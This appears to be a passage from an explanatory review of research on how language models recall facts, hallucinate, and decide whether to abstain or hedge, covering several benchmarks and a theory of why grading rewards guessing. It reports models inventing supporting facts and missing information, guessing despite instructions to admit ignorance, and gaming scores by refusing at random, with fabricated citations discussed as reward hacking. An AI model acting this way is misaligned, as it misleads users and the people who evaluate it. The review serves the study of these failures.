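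To isolate the facts, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the factual statements from each trace. Gemini models then removed statements that repeated the question, as well as any that presented the correct answer, or the answer the model had given, as the solution. Gemini 2.5 Flash received the remaining list as extra context and answered again with reasoning off. For comparison, it also received a meaningless sentence repeated to the same length. Here is what happened when the question was the name of the tenth king of Nepal:

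| Reasoning | Text before the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off | None | Jitari Malla (wrong) |
| On | The model's own trace, which lists ten kings | Birendra (right) |
| Off | Facts from the trace, without the tenth king | Birendra (right) |
| Off | Filler as long as the facts | Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king (wrong) |

On both question sets, the facts worked much better than filler and recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning. On EntityQuestions, with reasoning on, replacing the trace with the list of facts worked as well as full reasoning and used far less text.

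The Nepal question involves more step-by-step reasoning than most. Once the model has listed nine kings in order, it only has to recall who came after the ninth. The list makes the question easier, much as the opening of an article did in WikiProfile, except that here the model wrote the text itself. Something similar may explain why thinking nearly closed GPT-5's gap on reverse questions, since a model can name several bands in its trace and recall the bassist of each.

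The filter kept facts that mentioned the answer in some other connection, so a list could still hint at the right name. When the researchers removed every mention of the answer, the lists helped less, but still clearly more than filler. A more serious problem is that the model may have recalled Birendra first and then written facts that fit him. Those facts would help a second run find him even if they had not helped the first. Using only facts that the model wrote before the answer first appeared would settle this.

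Models can also learn to write useful facts. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add connecting facts to a few retrieved ones, and rewarded it when a second, unchanging model answered correctly with them. They estimated that direct questions had failed to bring out more than half of the added facts. But the retrieved facts had already supplied some cues, so this was not purely closed-book recall.

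### When the cue is false

A model that writes its own cues can also write false ones. Gekhman and colleagues took 100 traces per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash and checked each extracted fact with a web search. The table shows how often a trace ended in a correct answer:

| | All facts correct | At least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

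Hard questions could cause both the false facts and the wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question, using questions that had at least ten traces with correct facts and at least ten with a false fact. They plotted each question's success rate with a false fact against its success rate with correct facts. If false facts had no effect, the slope should be 1. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, which the researchers interpret as a harmful effect of false facts.

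Noise would also produce a slope below 1. Ten traces give only a rough estimate of a question's true success rate, and random error in the horizontal variable flattens a fitted line. If false facts did nothing, the expected slope would be

slope = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true success rates across questions and E is the average variance of the error in estimating them. If the true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each question has n traces with correct facts, this works out at n / (n + 2). The slope would be 0.83 with 10 such traces per question, 0.93 with 25 and 0.96 with 50. Noise could therefore explain much of the result, and all of it if most questions were near the minimum.

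The line is flatter still because the researchers left out questions on which both kinds of trace always succeeded or always failed. Those questions would have been points at the two ends of the line of no effect, where they would have pulled the slope most strongly towards 1.

Better evidence comes from another test in the same paper, in which Gekhman and colleagues calculated how accurate the model would be if it kept only certain traces:

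| Traces kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those with facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those with only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Each row averages success rates over the same questions, so neither a flattened line nor a difference in difficulty can explain the gains. Requiring the facts to be correct added 1.1 and 1.4 points. The difference between traces with and without false facts must be larger, because the middle row includes both kinds of trace. But it is far smaller than the 15 and 39 points in the first comparison, unless false facts were rare.

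Even a real difference wouldn't show that the false facts cause the wrong answers, because a model that has already selected the wrong king may generate a reign to match. Replacing one true fact in a list with a false one, and leaving the rest unchanged, would directly test whether false facts cause wrong answers.

### Whether models have learned to search

Much of the training for reasoning models uses maths and code, where a good trace is a chain of deductions. Ma and Hewitt tested whether such models also search their memory well in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026). They added "think step-by-step" to the questions they gave four reasoning models. This should have made no difference if the models were already searching as well as they could.

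On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google users, the phrase raised the share of right answers by 0.8 points on average. The increase was statistically significant in four of eight comparisons. On maths problems, the phrase slightly lowered the scores of three models, and Ma and Hewitt conclude that reasoning for recall has more room to improve than reasoning for maths. However, the strongest model, GPT-5.2, doesn't fit this conclusion, because it gained 1.2 points on maths, more than on either set of factual questions.

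Training had a larger effect. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. The reward depended on the final answer and its format, not on what the trace contained. As a comparison, they fine-tuned the original model on its own successful traces. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

| Question set | Original model | Fine-tuned on its own successful traces | Reinforcement learning |
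|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA (several steps) | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

Some of the gain on TriviaQA may come from facts the model learned during training, since the training and test questions come from the same collection. The other gains are a better measure of recall. They were modest, and the one on SimpleQA was not statistically significant.

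The model may not have learned to search better. Its traces on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in the traces' reasoning. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and answered "Abdul Hamid", while the trained one named Rudyard Kipling at once. Another trace did look like a search. When asked which country has the Manuel M. Torres dam, the trained model tried Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia. It then recalled the dam's fuller name, Manuel Moreno Torres, and its river, and returned to Mexico.

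Models can gain as much without any written reasoning. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of training in *Beyond Reasoning* on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but told them to answer immediately. They also removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose by 6 to 11 points, compared with 10 for GPT-OSS-20B. The training mostly made the models more likely to give correct answers that they already gave occasionally. One or two samples after training often did as well as 16 or 32 before it, and the gap between the models before and after training had largely closed by 256 samples.

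Switching reasoning on showed the opposite pattern, and the gap between reasoning on and off often grew with k. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that training makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, while a reasoning trace lets it produce answers it otherwise couldn't. Pass@k curves for GPT-OSS-20B before and after Ma and Hewitt's training would show whether the model had learned to give answers it could already produce more often or to produce new ones.

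### When to stop searching

Most of the benefit of a reasoning trace comes early. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025), GPT-5 answered 20.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly with minimal reasoning and 41.4% at low effort, with traces of about 480 tokens. Beyond that, longer traces brought no consistent improvement in most of the 14 models tested.

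Raising the reasoning effort changed how often the models answered. When GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high effort on SimpleQA, its rate of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. Grok-3 mini's rate fell by 4.4 points, mostly because it abstained more.

Zhao and colleagues see signs of confirmation bias in the longer traces. In one, GPT-OSS-20B went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" while inventing support for that year, which was wrong. They also report that wrong final answers first appear earlier at high effort, 17% of the way through the trace instead of 46%. Since the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, the wrong answers probably appeared later when counted in tokens. Still, the model failed to reject these answers even though most of the trace remained.

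The paper also gives a theoretical reason why searching must eventually stop helping:

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; p | c)

Here A is the correct answer, R the model's reply, p the trained model and c the question, and I measures how much information one variable carries about another. However long the model reasons, its reply can't carry more information about the correct answer than the model already contains. Further search can improve the reply if the model stored the fact, but otherwise it only adds opportunities to guess, so the right time to stop depends on whether the fact is there. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise found in experiments on scientific and mathematical reasoning that asking a model to reconsider doesn't reliably make up for missing knowledge, whereas providing relevant outside information often does.

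Long searches are less likely to succeed, if only because hard questions take longer. Before training, Ma and Hewitt's model wrote an average of 41 tokens for TriviaQA questions it got right and 174 for those it got wrong. But several of Zhao and colleagues' models became more likely to answer as their reasoning traces grew, and reasoning training itself may encourage this.

Several separate searches indicate whether a model can recall an answer better than one long search does. When Zhao and colleagues took the most common reply from 15 traces, accuracy improved little in most models, but all five models tested gave fewer wrong answers, usually because they abstained more often. Different wrong answers can split the vote, while every "I don't know" counts towards the same reply. With only one trace, a model may give a guess even though it would abstain in most others.

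## Declining to answer, and why models guess instead

A model that guesses in one trace but abstains in most others is inconsistent, though the guess isn't necessarily a mistake. Whether a model should answer or say "I don't know" depends on how likely its answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### When abstaining pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and a model's best answer has probability p of being right. Answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so the model should always answer. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response on a test that scores replies as 0 or 1 and gives 0 for abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

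If each wrong answer costs k points, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)k

This is positive only when p is above k / (1 + k). A grader who wants models to answer only when their confidence is above t can therefore set the penalty at

k = t / (1 − t)

At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. A model with a confidence of 0.6 would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should abstain. At t = 0.5, the penalty is 1 point and the same answer would earn 0.2, so the model should give it. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. This looks like a slip, since a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two-thirds.)

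Some exams for people penalize wrong answers, including India's JEE and NEET and earlier versions of the American SAT. On a one-point question with five options, a quarter-point penalty means a blind guess scores zero on average. The exam instructions state the rule in advance, and Kalai and colleagues want the same for models. In what they call an open-rubric evaluation, the prompt states the penalty for an error, if any, and the grader checks whether the model abstains more when the penalty is higher.

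Take an invented model that faces 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 70% on 30 and 20% on the other 30. It knows these chances exactly and answers only when they are above the threshold:

| Threshold t | Penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score | Score if it always answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 59 | 11 | 30 | 48 | 30 |
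| 0.75 | 3 | 38 | 2 | 60 | 32 | −40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 38 | 2 | 60 | 20 | −250 |

Kalai and colleagues call a model that adjusts in this way behaviourally calibrated. The model doesn't have to state its confidence in words, which is a separate skill. Even in this ideal case, abstaining reduces the number of right answers, because some of the withheld guesses would have been correct. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would give the model 65 when it guesses freely and 38 when it answers only if confident.

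### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a benchmark that does penalise wrong answers. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous ones. The researchers also tried the questions on leading models to make sure the set was hard enough.

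Models answer without documents or search. The prompt includes an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly, but it doesn't include a penalty, so it is not an open rubric. A second model sorts the answers into four groups. The heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model can't be certain without checking a table counts as not attempted. So does a reply that claims ignorance and then suggests two possible names, even if one of them is right.

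Three scores come from these counts:

accuracy = correct / all questions

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

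In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed 600 questions that it had published and others that had become too easy, corrected faulty questions, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, so results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers, about 12% of all questions. The model doesn't correctly answer 21% of questions, so its hallucination rate is about 12 / 21, or 57%. Because the accuracy and net score are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51 to 63%.

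Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the two lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Their accuracy must be well below Claude's. With a 4% hallucination rate, accuracy above about 66% would give a model a net score above 64 and a place in the top three, but Claude Fable 5.2 holds all three places at different effort settings.

Claude's 57% rate applies only to the fifth of questions that it doesn't answer correctly. When Claude does answer, it is right about 87% of the time (79 out of 91, leaving aside partial answers). Which model is more useful depends on how much harm wrong answers do. Suppose one of the Gemini models, with a 4% rate, had an accuracy of 60% (an invented figure). It would give wrong answers to 1.6% of all questions. Claude would give 19 more right answers per hundred questions and about 10 more wrong ones, so it would be the better choice unless a wrong answer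 did more than 1.8 times as much harm as a right one did good.

The two rates also don't show which model is the better judge of its own knowledge. The invented model above has a hallucination rate of 100% at a threshold of 0, 27% at 0.5 and 3% at 0.75, even though its knowledge and its estimate of its chances of being right stay the same.

### A model that refuses nearly everything

A model that refuses every question has a hallucination rate of zero, but its accuracy and net score are also zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a net score of zero would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in their original test, because only three scored above zero.

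This happened because most models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and such a model can raise its net score by refusing questions at random. GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, for a net score of about −10. Refusing a random half of the questions would have raised its score to about −5, even with no improvement in its ability to tell which questions it could answer correctly. On version 1.1, the leading scores are in the sixties, so a model that refused every question would no longer score close to the leaders.

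None of the original 36 models went that far. The most cautious one still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next 65%. On version 1.1, however, the third-lowest hallucination rate is 8%, from LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it is a very small model. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rises with size, but the hallucination rate doesn't consistently fall. LFM3-1.7B therefore probably can't answer most of the questions correctly and declines nearly all of those. That may be sensible for a model that knows little, but a low rate means something different in a model that knows a lot.

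The hallucination rate also misleads at the other extreme. A model that answers every question and gets 90% of them right has a hallucination rate of 100%, because the rate counts only the questions it didn't get right, and it abstained on none of those. If the model had good reason to be more than 50% confident in each answer, abstaining on any question would have lowered its expected net score.

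Artificial Analysis also uses the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, a ranking of overall ability. The index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, and doesn't use the net score. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered an extra 1% of all questions, each of which it now declines. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the index. Its wrong answers would still make up 12% of all questions, but the share it fails to answer correctly would fall from 21% to 20%. Its hallucination rate would therefore rise from 57% to 60%, subtracting 0.14 points. A very accurate model can thus lower its index score by answering questions it would otherwise decline, even if it gets them all right.

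### Questions that nobody could answer

AA-Omniscience asks for facts that exist. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues assembled from 20 datasets, mostly tests something else. It contains over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, for one of six reasons:

| Category | Why the model should abstain |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | There is no documented answer that people agree on |
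| False premise | The question assumes something untrue |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views or experience |
| Underspecified context | The description leaves out a necessary detail |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user wants to know |

Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the maths questions by taking ordinary word problems and deleting everything before the final question. The remaining question might be how many apples someone has left, with no mention of how many there were. A model can detect that omission by reading carefully, but a question about an obscure birthday contains no sign that the model will fail to recall the date. Şenol and colleagues' results suggested that detecting missing information in a question and detecting a gap in recall take partly separate skills.

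The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Llama 3.1 8B, which judges the replies, agreed with human labels on 88% of a test sample. The scores include some hedged answers.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, the newest of which date from early 2025. Size hardly mattered, since Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often on average. Training for reasoning reduced abstention, which was 24% lower on average in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B than in the ordinary chat models they were made from. It dropped even on maths and science questions, where the reasoning models were more accurate. When a problem lacked necessary information, these models often invented it and then solved the problem.

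When the researchers let s1.1 use up to 4,096 reasoning tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but it abstained just as often on one maths set and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning traces contained more doubt than the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models detect that a problem has no solution but fail to report it.

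Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding models for correct answers makes them less likely to abstain. Their best evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The first two stages, which used example dialogues and then pairs of better and worse replies, mostly raised abstention, although it fell sharply for questions with missing context. The last stage rewarded the model for verifiably correct work on maths and on following instructions, and abstention fell. The two reasoning models are weaker evidence because they learned by imitating written traces, so rewards could have affected them only through the model that wrote those traces.

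These results don't apply directly to failed recall, because on factual questions more reasoning made one of Zhao and colleagues' models guess more and another abstain more.

A system prompt that described when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without making them refuse many more answerable questions. The models could evidently recognise more of these situations than they acted on by default. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that a prompt can make up for poor reasoning about uncertainty.

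### Why pretraining leads to false answers

Kalai and colleagues' theory of why models guess has two parts. The first is that pretraining produces some false statements even if every statement in the training text is true. They prove this by relating writing text to the easier task of telling valid statements from errors.

Take a set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors. Half of the test items come from the training distribution, which contains only valid statements, and half are errors picked at random. Now use the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. If this classifier mislabels a share M of the items, then

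error rate of the model ≥ 2M − V/E − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it labels valid and the total probability the training distribution assigns to them.

A single birthday has one valid date and 364 errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so it labels every date an error. It is wrong about the valid half of the test items, so M is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. According to the formula, the model must give a wrong date at least 1 − 1/364 of the time, or 99.73%. It actually does so 364 times out of 365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

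The formula must allow for a model that always says "I don't know" and so makes no errors. Such a model gives a probability of 1 to a reply that never occurs in this training text, which makes δ equal to 1 and reduces the lower bound to zero. It avoids false dates only by departing from the text it was supposed to imitate, and pretraining works against that. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is not zero, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, so ordinary training should bring δ close to zero. As evidence, they cite GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards.

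The proof therefore applies to base models. Post-training can make δ arbitrarily large, for instance by making "I don't know" common, and Kalai and colleagues accept that false answers are inevitable only in base models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the stronger claim that basic limits and imperfect data guarantee some hallucinations, and that bad incentives add to them. But limits on knowledge guarantee only that a model can't answer every question correctly, and it could still decline to answer instead of giving a false answer.

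### Facts that appear only once

The inequality links false answers to M but doesn't predict how large M will be. For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate the errors from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. Suppose a training text mentions Einstein's birthday six times, Marie Curie's twice, and two other people's once each. Two of the ten mentions are singletons, so the singleton rate is 20%.

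The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used it to estimate how much of a distribution a sample has missed. If many items have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all. In the example, about 20% of further birthday questions should concern people whom the text never mentioned, and a base model that answers them will nearly always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than the singleton rate minus some corrections. The largest correction is often

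(35 + 6 ln N) / √N

where N is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, it comes to 90 percentage points and the guarantee is useless. With a million examples it is 12 points, and with 100 million it is 1.5.

The errors concern people who were never mentioned, and the singletons are used only to estimate how many such people there are. The result therefore doesn't mean that models get single-mention facts wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a suitable learning procedure can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate. To do so, it must get almost every fact in its training text right, including those that appear only once.

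Real models don't manage that. In Calderon and colleagues' study, even the strongest ones failed to recall many facts they had stored. The singleton rate can't account for these failures, since the facts were very probably in the training text. The more general inequality does cover them, because M counts every mislabelled statement, whatever the reason, but it doesn't show how common they should be. So this part of the theory explains false answers much better after an encoding failure than after a recall failure.

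The proof also assumes that each right answer is a random pick from the possible ones and that no fact gives a clue to another. Birthdays nearly fit these assumptions, but a model can use when the railway arrived or the mayor's term of office to narrow down a library's opening year, and so do better than the bound.

*Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier version of the theorem, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. One form of that bound becomes meaningless once the training text is large compared with the number of statements it leaves out, and Kalai and Vempala fixed this only by adding an assumption about how probabilities are spread over those statements. The 2025 theorem has no term that causes this problem, and its guarantee gets tighter as N grows, but it relies instead on the assumption of random answers.

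### Why post-training leaves guessing in place

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it hasn't learned the answer in pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common evaluations discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, but its grading instructions may still lead it to score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains false details.

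If two models have the same knowledge, but one always admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will score higher on nearly all of these benchmarks. Developers who want to top the leaderboards will therefore favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few extra hallucination tests can change this while the main benchmarks stay as they are. They would rather add stated penalties for wrong answers to established benchmarks, including those for programming.

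How much a model gains by guessing depends on the kind of question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that on multiple-choice tests a guess beats abstention even if the model knows nothing, whereas on open questions the model needs at least some information. Suppose a model abstains on 30% of the questions in a test. Guessing blindly on those questions would raise its accuracy by 7.5 points if each has four options, but by less than 0.1 points if each asks for a birthday. Accuracy scores therefore give developers a good reason to encourage guesses between a few likely answers, but hardly any reason to encourage invented dates. A model could still learn a general habit of answering from questions where guessing helps and carry it over to questions where it barely does.

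Something like a habit would also explain why models guess when told not to. DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays although it was told to answer only if it knew. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the AA-Omniscience questions it didn't get right, although it was told that admitting ignorance was better. Kalai and colleagues describe models as always being in "test-taking" mode, which fits a habit, but a model that followed the instructions would give the same replies if it were overconfident.

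*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises a related objection. Kalai and colleagues name two causes of false answers, the inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for answering instead of abstaining, but they analyse training in theory and don't separate the two causes by experiment. The 2026 paper compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model should be about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but the honest reply differs.

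Leaderboard scores also don't directly change a model's parameters. A developer may use them to decide which version to release, but that only selects among models that training has already produced. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* distinguishes this kind of selection from the rewards used in training. Abstention fell in the last stage of Tülu 3's training, which is evidence that a reward for correctness can itself encourage guessing, although the drop was measured on unanswerable questions and the reward was for maths and instruction following.

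### Models under the same pressure

Large developers all compete on much the same leaderboards, but their models' hallucination rates differ widely, so the leaderboards alone don't determine how models behave. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both had an accuracy of 39%, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and Grok 4 had a rate of 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% with an accuracy of only 16%. On version 1.1, the rate is about 57% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 4% for the two Gemini 4 models.

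Google's models have also changed a great deal. Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91% on the original questions, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. The questions and the grading model have since changed, so we can't tell exactly how much of the fall to 4% is real, but these changes probably don't explain most of it. Gemini 4's low rates show that a developer can produce a capable model that rarely gives a wrong answer in place of "I don't know", despite right-or-wrong leaderboards.

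This counts against a strong version of the theory, in which nothing can improve until the main benchmarks change. It is compatible with a weaker version, in which accuracy scores encourage developers to build models that guess, but some developers resist. The leaderboards have also begun to change. The Intelligence Index now gives separate credit for a low hallucination rate, and for very accurate models that credit can outweigh the credit for additional right answers. If developers respond to scores, as the theory holds, some of them should now be training their models to abstain more. The scores alone are not enough to establish that this happened at Google.

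A model that guesses a lot can still get the top net score if its accuracy is high enough. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the original questions, with a net score of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's. These figures imply that Gemini got about 53% of the questions right and 40% wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with far fewer wrong answers, but it too answers wrongly, rather than declining, on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. A one-point penalty for wrong answers is evidently too small to put the most cautious models on top.

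An open-rubric test of Claude and Gemini would help explain the difference between them. If Claude gave far fewer wrong answers when the prompt raised the penalty for them from 1 to 9 points, its high rate would reflect a low default threshold for answering. If the number hardly changed, Claude would either be overconfident about those answers or have a habit of answering that instructions don't override.

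### Training that rewards abstention

The same arithmetic applies when the points are a reward in training. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers a question several times, and training makes the replies that score above the average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that in 16 attempts a model gives one right answer and three wrong ones, and abstains 12 times. The table shows how far each kind of reply is above or below the average reward:

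| Reward for right / abstained / wrong | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | +0.94 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 1 / 0 / −1 | +1.13 | +0.13 | −0.88 |

Training with the first reward discourages abstaining exactly as much as it discourages wrong answers. Training with the second strongly discourages wrong answers, encourages abstaining, and encourages right answers most of all, so a model that can learn to give the right answer reliably will get a higher reward for answering than for abstaining. When none of the attempts is right, the first reward is zero for every reply and the model learns nothing, but the second still encourages it to abstain.

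Researchers have worked on this kind of training for some years. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites two examples: R-Tuning, which teaches models to say "I don't know", and TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning to make them more truthful. Post-training can also raise abstention without explicitly rewarding it, as the first two stages of Tülu 3 mostly did. In the related case of Prato and colleagues' diarists, models learned from examples to stop at the end of what they had stored.

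A fall in the hallucination rate is not enough to show that such training has worked. Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 50 right. After training, it abstains on 40 of them. The result depends on which 40 it picks:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Abstains at random | 30 | 30 | 40 | 43% | 0 |
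| Abstains mostly where it would be wrong | 45 | 15 | 40 | 27% | 30 |

Random abstention more than halves the hallucination rate, but only because the model answers fewer questions. To do better, the model must abstain based on a signal that differs between the questions it would get right and those it would get wrong. Without such a signal, its best strategy under any penalty is to answer every question if its overall accuracy is above the threshold and to refuse every question otherwise.

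## What models say about their own uncertainty

An unsure model can give a hedged answer instead of abstaining, which keeps correct guesses that abstaining would lose. Hedging helps only if the expressed doubt is informative, and a hedge can be informative in one way but misleading in another.

### Three standards for a hedge

A hedge is calibrated if the confidence it expresses matches how often such answers are right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It is faithful if it matches how often the model gives the same answer when asked again. It is useful if it helps a reader decide what to do, such as whether to look the answer up.

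The invented library opened in 1911. In ten samples, a model gives the date as 1924 seven times, 1911 twice and 1909 once. Suppose the model is right on 55% of all questions, but when seven of its ten samples agree, the majority answer is right only 40% of the time. A local historian checks any date for which the model's confidence is below 50%.

| Reply | Calibrated | Faithful | Useful to the historian |
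|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm 70% sure it was 1924." | No, such answers are right 40% of the time | Yes, seven of ten samples agree | No, the wrong date goes unchecked |
| "I'm 40% sure it was 1924." | Yes | No | Yes, the historian checks the date |
| "I'm 55% sure it was 1924," with the same figure for every other question | Yes, over all questions | No | No, the historian never checks anything |

The last row shows why calibration alone is a weak standard. A model can be perfectly calibrated over a set of questions even if its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Giving right answers higher confidence is called discrimination, which researchers usually measure with the AUC.

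### The case for faithfulness

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that models are too poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones to abstain well, and should aim for faithful hedges instead. In the studies they review, confidence separates right from wrong factual answers with AUCs of roughly 0.70 to 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 that answers 25% of questions wrongly. To cut that to 5% by abstaining, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUC of 0.85 it would still lose about 28%, and the loss falls below 5% only at an AUC of 0.95 or more.

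Hedging avoids this loss. If a model has 60% confidence in each of a group of answers and 60% of them are right, it can avoid the errors only by withholding the whole group. A model that hedges can give all the answers and mark them as uncertain. Yona and colleagues would call only confident errors "hallucinations". They say this definition removes the trade-off between trust and usefulness, but 40% of the answers are still wrong. Hedging lets the reader decide whether to rely on an answer, and the reader may know how serious a mistake would be and may be able to look the answer up.

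Faithfulness also looks easier to achieve than discrimination. To discriminate perfectly, a model would need a signal that matches the outside world, whereas a faithful hedge only has to match a quantity that depends on the model's own parameters. For an answer A, that quantity is

conf(A) = 1 − samples that contradict A / all samples

and a reply that makes a single claim scores

faithfulness = 1 − |dec − conf|

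Here dec, for decisiveness, is how likely a reader would think the answer is to be correct, judging only by the wording. In the library example, conf is 0.7. "I'm 70% sure" scores 1 and "I'm 40% sure" scores 0.7. "It was 1924" has a decisiveness of about 1, so it also scores 0.7, although it expresses no doubt.

A model that is seldom uncertain could get a high average score without ever hedging. To prevent this, researchers give each level of confidence equal weight in the average. The leading models then typically score 0.5 to 0.7. Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. This is true of a model that always sounds certain, but a model that said "I'm 50% sure" every time would score 0.75 if confidence levels were spread evenly from 0 to 1. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't establish that a model's hedges depend on its confidence.

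Even a perfectly faithful model would mislead users when it is consistently wrong. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, so by this definition the faithful reply would be "isolationism", stated without doubt. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can correct them. That may be too pessimistic for recall failures. Qwen produced "unilateralism" as soon as it was given the first letter, so the problem was access to a word it had already stored. Sampling with a single wording may also make an answer look more stable than it is, since Kim and colleagues found that rewording a question can change the answer.

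### Doubt as a habit of style

Pretraining alone doesn't seem to teach a model to express doubt when it lacks knowledge. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 318 million parameters only on Classical Chinese and counted phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of" in its output. These phrases appeared at a rate of 8.3% for familiar kinds of question and 3.5% for questions outside its training text. The researchers explain this by a convention of the genre, in which an official begins with "this foolish minister does not know" and then gives a detailed answer. They suggest that the model learned this polite phrasing as part of the question-and-answer format, which unfamiliar questions didn't trigger.

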